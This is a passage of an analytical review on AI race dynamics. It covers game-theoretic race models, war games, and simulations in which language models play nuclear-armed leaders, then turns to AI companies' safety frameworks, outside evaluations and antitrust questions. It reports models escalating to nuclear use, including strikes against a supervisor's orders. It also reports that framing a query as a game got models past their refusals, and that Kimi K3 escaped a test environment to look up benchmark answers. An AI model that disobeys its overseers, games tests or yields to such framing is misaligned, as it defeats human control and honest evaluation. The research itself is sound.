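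In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information about rivals makes a safe pace easier to sustain, the opposite of its effect in the 2013 model. They assume that a firm's new models stay hidden until it deploys them. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival notices, so at intermediate levels of risk a safe pace is possible only if the delay is short enough. In the 2013 model, teams chose their level of safety once, so they could adjust it to a rival's capability but couldn't reward a rival for holding back. Firms that can watch and respond can reward a rival by staying slow for as long as it does.

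Even then, transparency doesn't always help. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping is permanent, and firms may doubt whether their rival is rational. If a firm learns only very slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. Fast enough detection prevents this, but at middling levels of trust, a smaller improvement can make matters worse. Each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. In this model, competing firms never stop development earlier than a single firm would.

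### When regulation helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who copy whatever strategy earns the most. A careless developer works v times as fast as a careful one but has a probability p of losing everything. If the final prize is large and close and everyone is careless, they reach it v times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. The group gains from carelessness only if v(1 − p) is more than 1. For v = 1.5, p must be below 33%.

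A careless developer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize instead of half, so carelessness spreads whenever p is below 1 − 1/(3v), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, a rule that enforces caution makes the developers themselves better off. Above 78%, they are careful without it. Below 33%, the rule makes them worse off because they lose more by slowing down than they gain in safety. The range in which rules help is wider when there are more competitors.

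If the prize is distant, income from ordinary products matters more, and careful strategies usually win without regulation. Strict monitoring can then stop developers from taking risks that they would be better off taking.

Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out effects on the public. A 30% chance of disaster falls in what they call the innovation zone, where rules do harm, but few members of the public exposed to that risk would agree. When a risk falls mostly on outsiders, the case for regulation starts well below 33%. The finding that rules can be useless or harmful should therefore be applied mainly to failures that hurt the developer more than anyone else.

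The effect of a safety rule also depends on which companies it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose system and others that adapt it for particular fields. In the model, a weak safety minimum imposed only on the adapters can make the final products less safe than having no rule at all. This may be because the original developer does less, knowing that its customers must do more. In one example from the model, regulating only the original developer improves safety slightly.

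Researchers have recently used several models to study whether rules should limit the speed of AI development or the number of companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on research. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top human experts, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule on research, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. If every laboratory must instead spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but can race as before, the chance falls only to 53.6%. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

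Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusts the strength of competition until racing laboratories choose the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that laboratories race, but it does show how much a common rule could change if they race that hard and the danger is that great.

Gan also finds that the race slows to the common rule's pace if every laboratory publishes its discoveries immediately, because no laboratory can then get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

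In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn assume that the industry has a fixed pool of resources and find that splitting it among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, so mergers could reduce the risk. They also find that if the market is large enough, firms race even though they can expect success to leave them worse off.

Competition can also lead firms to wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms release products too early when being first brings a large advantage. But a firm may also wait to learn from its rivals' experiments. If enough firms wait, too few enter the market, and a regulator who slowed them further would not address that problem.

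### Choosing between the models

| Model | Main assumption | Racing lowers safety when | Racing leaves safety alone, or raises it, when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Highest score always wins; safety chosen once | Enmity is high and cutting corners gains a lot | Nobody knows any capability and µ is at least en |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Luck affects who wins | Small leads are decisive | Small leads hardly matter |
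| Stafford and colleagues | States learn over time | A capable laggard is very hostile | The laggard is weak or only moderately hostile, until it catches up |
| Roussel and colleagues | States either race or pause | Losing seems worse than the risk of catastrophe | Catastrophe costs each state enough |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Firms can change speed | Risk is low, or middling with long secrecy | Risk is high enough to frighten the firms |
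| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Stopping is permanent | Trust is low or detection very slow | Development stops no later than a single firm would stop it |
| Han and colleagues | Developers copy success | The prize is close and the risk is below a threshold | The risk is higher, or the prize is distant and monitoring is good |
| Gan | Laboratories share the hazard | Laboratories keep their findings private | All publish immediately |
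| Choi and colleagues | Firms choose when to release | Being first pays | Waiting to learn from rivals pays more |

Researchers could measure some of the quantities on which these models differ. They could estimate decisiveness by checking how many customers a laboratory gains when its model is slightly better than its closest rival's. They could also record how many weeks each safety test delays a release, and whether safer products lose or gain sales. If safer products gain sales, the basic trade-off in most of these models is too harsh. Auditors could measure how long a new model stays inside a company before rivals learn what it can do. The length of that period largely determines whether disclosure would calm the race.

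Enmity is harder to measure, because leaders have reasons to misstate it. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." That answer suggests a problem of trust, which verification could solve, but a firm that always gains by hurrying could give the same answer. It would also like everyone to pause, and would then be tempted to carry on alone. How a laboratory acts once it can verify that its rivals have stopped would be better evidence.

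The chance of catastrophe is the hardest quantity to estimate, because nobody can repeat the development of superintelligence and count the failures. It also greatly affects the predictions of Gan's model, in which no level of competition makes laboratories settle at the assumed racing speed if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%.

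## What war games and simulated crises show

A war game puts players in the place of competitors and records what they do, rather than calculating what the competitors would choose. AI researchers have used two designs. In one, people play governments and companies racing to build powerful AI, which can suggest how such a race might go. In the other, language models play state leaders in a military crisis, and researchers count how often the models escalate. The results can suggest what AI might recommend to armies that adopt it.

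### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams, usually of two or three people, play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, every team picks two policy actions, from a treaty offer to a naval blockade, and divides its research effort between projects without seeing what the others have chosen. Teams may keep their moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. A team that reaches "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did, must roll dice to determine whether its system is safe.

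Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. The other 38 were for existing groups, including think tanks and charities (seven games), university courses (seven) and AI companies (four). At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

In the games the paper describes, companies almost always raced when research was public. They spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, and then often neglected it themselves. In quite a few games the runner-up attacked the leader, for instance by hacking, to stop it from finishing. Teams agreed to slow down or build the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team secretly broke the agreement. The paper reports these frequencies in words such as "usually" and "a few", and doesn't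 count how often players raced or cooperated.

In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to take the final step of deploying its system whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team chose to wait, although many players knew the risks well. In some games, players had agreed to pause earlier, before AI became that advanced, and those games often went better.

Games also went better when governments recognised the danger early, built up trust over several turns and agreed on ways to check each other. Negotiations in the last turn usually failed. The facilitators came to think that an agreement also had to guarantee that whoever finished first would leave the other states independent. Without that guarantee, a losing state had reason to see its rival's success as a threat to its existence, and to attack. In the race models' terms, the guarantee would lower enmity.

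These findings are weaker evidence than 43 games might suggest. The same three people helped design the game, ran it, judged the results and wrote the paper, and they filled in a report form after only 17 games. They also designed the game so that companies would get ahead of governments unless governments acted early, so their finding that governments were slow partly reflects that rule. Most players were from Europe and North America, so the finding that "China" took safety at least as seriously as the United States reflects how Westerners imagine Chinese officials. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe the game as mainly a teaching tool.

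The players' refusal to wait is harder to dismiss, because people who worry about AI would probably be more careful than real executives. But the players had nothing real to lose, and waiting would have made the game dull.

### Speed against safety, for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a game with fixed rules and paid participants. The 340 people who finished it, recruited online, each ran an imaginary company against one rival. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The winner received 100 units, worth £2, but could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose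 with the winner's share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The expected earnings in this table follow from those rules.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always safe | 59 units each | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always unsafe | 61 units each | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe against an always safe rival | 109 units | 49 | 12 |
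| Always safe against an always unsafe rival | 5 units | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe choices participants actually made, from round 2 | 64% | 56% | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, reckless play was profitable. At 90%, two players who were always reckless could expect about 14 pence each, compared with £1.18 for two careful players. Yet participants chose unsafe development just as often at 90% as at 60%. Before collecting data, the researchers had registered a prediction that these rates would differ. They had also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict their behaviour, but it did not.

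The rival's last move was a better predictor, since the odds of an unsafe choice roughly doubled after the rival had made one. But in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, this effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The claim in the paper's title has weaker support. The researchers tested for an effect of falling behind only after their predictions had failed. The effect was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses, and only when both players had just played safe. In a simpler analysis, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe choices.

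The experiment also can't show how much of the recklessness came from competition, because every player had a rival. A setback in the game hurt only the winner, whereas people who fear an AI race mostly fear harm to everyone else.

### Language models as heads of state

Much of the later work on language models builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented nations in simulations that included invasions and cyberattacks. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated significantly at the start. Peaceful actions were still more common, but most of the models occasionally chose extremely violent or nuclear ones. The 2026 paper also reports that Xu and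 colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning didn't prevent this behaviour.

These simulations did not compare the models with people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human experts in a two-move game about a conflict between the United States and China. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended partly on the model. A model's aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had it write out a discussion among the players or simply name the team's actions. The written discussions contained little real exchange, and the models failed to reflect the players' backgrounds and preferences.

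In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns across seven scenarios. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranked from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate the confusion of war, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one.

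| Share of its games in which the model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threats of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because simulated accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions.

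GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and never won in games without a deadline, but in games with one, it used them every time and won six out of eight. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. The deadlines came with different stories, though, so Payne can't fully separate their effects.

Other conclusions are less well supported. Payne argues that credible threats on both sides sped up conflict, citing the game in which Claude played itself and escalated to nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. But when GPT-5.2 played itself, credibility was also high, and neither side used nuclear weapons for 40 turns.

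### One model, three results

Two further studies tested GPT-5.2 along with other models. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models short written dilemmas and asked them to choose from a fixed list of actions. They used 151 basic scenarios, varied which country had the leading role, and ran every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, each model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8% and 23% of its answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

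Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told nine models that they were advising a nuclear-armed country against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt never mentioned civilians. GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of the 30 runs in each condition, even when its country was already winning comfortably.

GPT-5.2 launched almost every time in Touchent's test, used nuclear weapons in about two thirds of its games in Payne's, and seldom did in the benchmark. Part of the gap arises because Payne's figure counts games rather than answers. One of Payne's games contained about 31 choices, so even a 2% chance of nuclear use at each choice would lead to nuclear use in nearly half of all games. Reaching 95% of games would take a chance of about 9% per choice. The rest of the gap must come from how the researchers set up the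 problem.

Under Payne's rules, whichever side escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. The models saw the results of earlier turns and could learn this. Since a concession mostly loses territory under these rules, the absence of concessions is not very puzzling, though Payne calls it "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

Smaller changes also affect models' choices. In Touchent's test, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the English prompt, the rate rose to 93% when the model was told to do all its reasoning in English, and was 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. Jensen and colleagues found that seven of their eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models also chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added that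 the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. When only the order of the options changed, all five runs agreed on just 43% of the escalation questions.

In reply to the charge that the Cold War setting primed the models, Payne argues that the briefings can't have determined what they did, because every model played both sides with the same briefings and they still behaved very differently. This is good evidence that the differences between models are real. But the setting could still have pushed all three towards nuclear weapons, and comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal that. To test for it, Payne would need to run the same crisis with rules that sometimes reward backing down.

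### Do the players believe it?

A model may behave differently when it treats a crisis as an exercise. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly about launching a nuclear strike. Once Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game, all nine models took part. In Payne's simulation, Claude justified an aggressive opening by saying that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". A real leader's adviser would not call the crisis a scenario, so the wording suggests that Claude was treating it as an exercise.

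These tests therefore measure how models respond when they are given good reason to treat the crisis as unreal. Touchent defends the game framing because researchers already test models this way and it produces answers they can analyse. The framing also reveals a practical weakness, because an official who wanted a nuclear option from a model otherwise unlikely to give one could describe the crisis as a game.

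Human players also know that they are in a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other. No player faces an angry parliament or a general who disagrees. They argue that four teams can still produce a fairly plausible story because so few companies and states control frontier AI. They may be right about which actors matter, but that doesn't make a student in Cambridge behave like a Chinese minister.

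*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses models to test ideas from international relations, such as the effect of communication between rivals. It states that its main aim is not to claim that models mirror human leaders or states.

### Would a ministry give a model this job?

Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of such decisions. Both studies test models anyway because armed forces already use AI for analysis and decision support. A model could influence a decision by drafting the options a leader chooses from.

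This is a reasonable defence of the research, but if models only advise, researchers need to test whether a bad recommendation changes a person's decision. None of these simulations measured that. A better test would give officers the same crisis with advice from a hawkish model, a cautious model or no model, and compare their decisions.

### People and models compared

Deception was common in both designs. In Intelligence Rising, teams publicly promised restraint but secretly continued, and Payne's models often acted more aggressively than they had announced. Time pressure also made outcomes worse in both. Last-minute negotiations between people usually failed, and GPT-5.2 turned to nuclear weapons when a deadline meant certain defeat.

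The results conflict on restraint. Human players in Intelligence Rising sometimes paused or made agreements, while the models in Payne's game never conceded anything. This doesn't show that people are more cooperative than models, because the games were different. Intelligence Rising gave players time to negotiate and included conditions under which everyone lost together, whereas in Payne's game one side's gain was always the other's loss. When people and models played the same game, in the study by Lamparth and colleagues, the result was mixed. Payne cites that study as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than people, but the study's own wording is the more cautious "can be more aggressive".

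How much the models' answers vary is more useful to people drafting common rules than any single rate of nuclear use. A principle that states should test military AI before using it would allow almost any test. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every question, shuffling the order of the answers and varying the countries involved. Touchent's results are a reason to test in several languages as well. A ministry that tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Japanese, with its country already winning, would have seen no launches in 30 runs, but it would have seen 28 if it had used English and told the model to reason in English.

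## What the conduct of AI companies shows about competition and safety

Unlike players in a war game, AI companies can lose real customers, staff and investors. Many people expect this to make them cut testing and release early. Others think safety helps a company compete, because customers avoid products that might embarrass them, good researchers prefer careful employers, and courts award damages. They expect rivals then to have to match whichever company sets the highest standard, which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls a "race to the top".

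Both pressures can act on the same company at once. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition is "very real". The important question is which pressure is stronger when a safeguard would put the company at a disadvantage.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The leading laboratories publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the "High" level before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development.

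In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards on the protective side. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on threats from advanced AI.

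The clause has some logic, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from a careless company's model, a second such model adds less harm than the first did. But the clause also lets the least careful company loosen everyone else's rules, and OpenAI decides whether it has met its own conditions. As evidence about competition, the clause shows only that OpenAI wanted the option to loosen its rules.

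Anthropic's earlier scaling policy included a commitment to pause development if the company could not keep risk acceptable, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It told Business Insider that the reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

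Anthropic removed a safety rule and named its rivals as a reason, which is the most direct evidence for a race to the bottom. However, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the danger, in which one developer pauses while careless ones carry on, as a situation that "has not yet arisen". Blaming competitors is also a convenient excuse for any company that wants to escape a burdensome promise. Anthropic (2026) gave other aims in its announcement, such as making its decisions more transparent. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it simply broke its word.

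Anthropic's new promises mostly depend on what rivals do. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers or that coincide with a doubling in the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them.

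Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises don't cover. In the earlier example of two firms racing for a contract, Anthropic's commitment amounts to promising to test fully if the other firm does, so each firm has to know what the other is doing. Anthropic admits it will often lack this information.

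The promises may already apply. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models.

### Testing time and what outsiders may see

In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI had automated part of the testing, so shorter reviews aren't necessarily worse. To judge the change, one would need to know which tests OpenAI dropped and whether those tests had ever found a problem.

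Outside testers also work quickly. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June 2026. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR (2026) could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. For the next version, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. A company with no rivals might have waited for METR to write harder tasks, though it might also have seen no need to wait.

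METR has looked more closely at Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment (models pursuing goals that their developers didn't intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low. But their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause one, which becomes less reassuring as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

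In November, with much more access, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from the July models was low, but Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration, and the review finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

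An understatement could come from commercial pressure or from honest error about something hard to measure. The redactions are more clearly a result of competition. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, so the main effect was that the public could not check them.

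It is less clear whether this secrecy makes the race more dangerous, because in some of the mathematical models companies take more care when they know less about one another. But the redactions certainly weaken outside oversight. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from judgments made in private, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control.

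Anthropic has reduced its control over outside reviewers. It had the right to veto the October review, although it redacted nothing. From 15 October, it gave six staff at METR, a third-party evaluator, nearly the same internal access as its own risk team and had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

### Does good practice spread?

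Amodei gives an example of the race to the top. When a new recruit says that a responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or companies, so readers can't check this claim.

The spread of safety frameworks is easier to check. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The later companies may have been imitating the first, but governments were also asking for such documents, and at a summit in Seoul that May sixteen companies promised to write one. Copying a framework also commits a company to little if the company can revise it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

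Letting outsiders in is a bigger commitment for a company. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger that the company's models might act against human wishes, and METR's independent review was published alongside it. Four months later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the AI agents they use internally. Google, Meta and OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example, or they may have agreed because METR asked all four at once and none wanted to be the one that refused.

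Government institutes test models too. The Decoder reported that the British and American institutes jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with cyberattacks. This is little evidence either way about Moonshot's willingness to cooperate, because anyone can download Kimi K3 and test it.

Anthropic's record is mixed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an argument between Amodei and the safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin pointed to the company's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on automating AI research, the dropped pause commitment and a draft bill that would override many state laws. Amodei replied by citing choices that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying a model, filtering biological requests very strictly, refusing to sell to companies based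 in China and falling out with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly but thinks other considerations compelled several of them.

Even if every item on Amodei's list was a pure sacrifice, the list shows only that one company made sacrifices for safety. A race to the top also requires that company's rivals to follow, and they don't always. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls on AI technology, while Anthropic still backs them.

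### Moonshot's measured cut

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a better test because the company measured what it gave up. Before its release, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

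| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's performance by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the improvement over K3. It fell slightly behind DeepSeek's model, which it would have beaten without the cuts, as would be expected if Moonshot meant what it said. Companies rarely describe such a decision in a product launch, and Maier (2026) calls the account frank in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Outsiders can test the released model but not the uncut one, so only Moonshot knows how much performance it gave up.

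The direct benefit to the public is probably small, because an attacker who wants the best free model for breaking into computers can use DeepSeek's instead until DeepSeek makes a similar cut.

The sacrifice doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot either. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On 3 December it led all open-weight models on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). But few customers choose a model for its ability to attack networks. The case is an encouraging sign for safeguards that take little away from customers, but it can't show whether a company would accept one that delayed a release by three months.

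Moonshot also had good reason to look responsible whatever its rivals did, so it was not necessarily responding to customers. K3 had escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers, two governments had publicly reported that it lacked safeguards, and the White House had accused the company of using banned chips.

### Testimony from people with something to gain

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of them probably own shares that rise in value when their employer moves fast, so signing went partly against their own interests. But a slowdown that applied to every company would not put their employer behind, and signing was easier than asking their employer to slow down alone. People who saw no problem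 had no reason to sign, so the letter isn't evidence of how common the worry is.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories. It would let the government block risky training runs, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

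Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A delay for all companies would keep Anthropic's best model ahead for longer. But a waiting period would first bind the company with the strongest model, which may well be Anthropic.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside the company. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Görgen, who advises a Brazilian ministry and has quite different politics, made a similar complaint about earlier plans by Amodei, Hassabis and Altman in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026). He described the regulators they wanted as "pre-designed by the regulated".

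The charge fits some provisions better than others. Compulsory testing burdens small laboratories more than large ones, and a federal law that replaced stricter state laws would help every big developer. It is less clear how Anthropic would gain from a government that can stop its training runs. Sacks isn't neutral either, since he co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies. A rule that benefits the company that proposes it may still make AI safer, so legislators need to judge the rule as well as the company's motive.

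On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to collaborate. But he objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. Each company may prefer a measure that suits its own models, but Anthropic still gave comparable figures to a direct competitor.

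Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. But Cotra notes that after a series of incidents with misaligned models in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, so one company can evidently slow down a little. Nobody outside the two companies knows how much they lost by slowing down, or whether either would have kept doing so if the other had pulled ahead.

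### May competitors agree to slow down?

Even AI companies that trusted each other would have a legal problem if they agreed to slow down. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less or sell later is a clear example because it harms customers. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies defending a joint slowdown would be making much the same argument.

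Within a week of Amodei's September essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). To win, they will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, since executives can legally hold the same opinion and lobby for the same law.

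Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the request for an exemption as "a ruse" and proposes its own structure for safety talks. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

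Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private pact to delay models. It is a much smaller obstacle to sharing test methods or warnings about dangerous behaviour, because sharing them doesn't keep products from customers, and it largely disappears if a legislature orders the delay. This is a reason to prefer public rules to private deals. Anthropic's conditional promises fall somewhere in between. A company can publish such promises without negotiating with anyone, but if several companies published matching ones and then all slowed down together, a plaintiff would probably call that an agreement.

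### Competition, money, haste or belief

A company can be careless even without a rival. It may need revenue to pay for its data centres, its managers may not want to miss a date they promised, or they may sincerely believe that the model is safe and the remaining tests are a waste of time. The number of tests can also be a misleading measure of care, because a company may test less often in order to test better. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, explaining that frequent testing had left its staff too little time for thorough testing.

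These causes would leave different traces in a company's records.

| Main cause | When testing would shrink most |
|---|---|
| Competition | Just after a rival's launch, or when a lead is narrow |
| Money | Before a funding round or after a poor quarter, whatever rivals are doing |
| Haste | Before any date that managers have announced |
| Belief | On tests that staff expect the model to pass, at any time |

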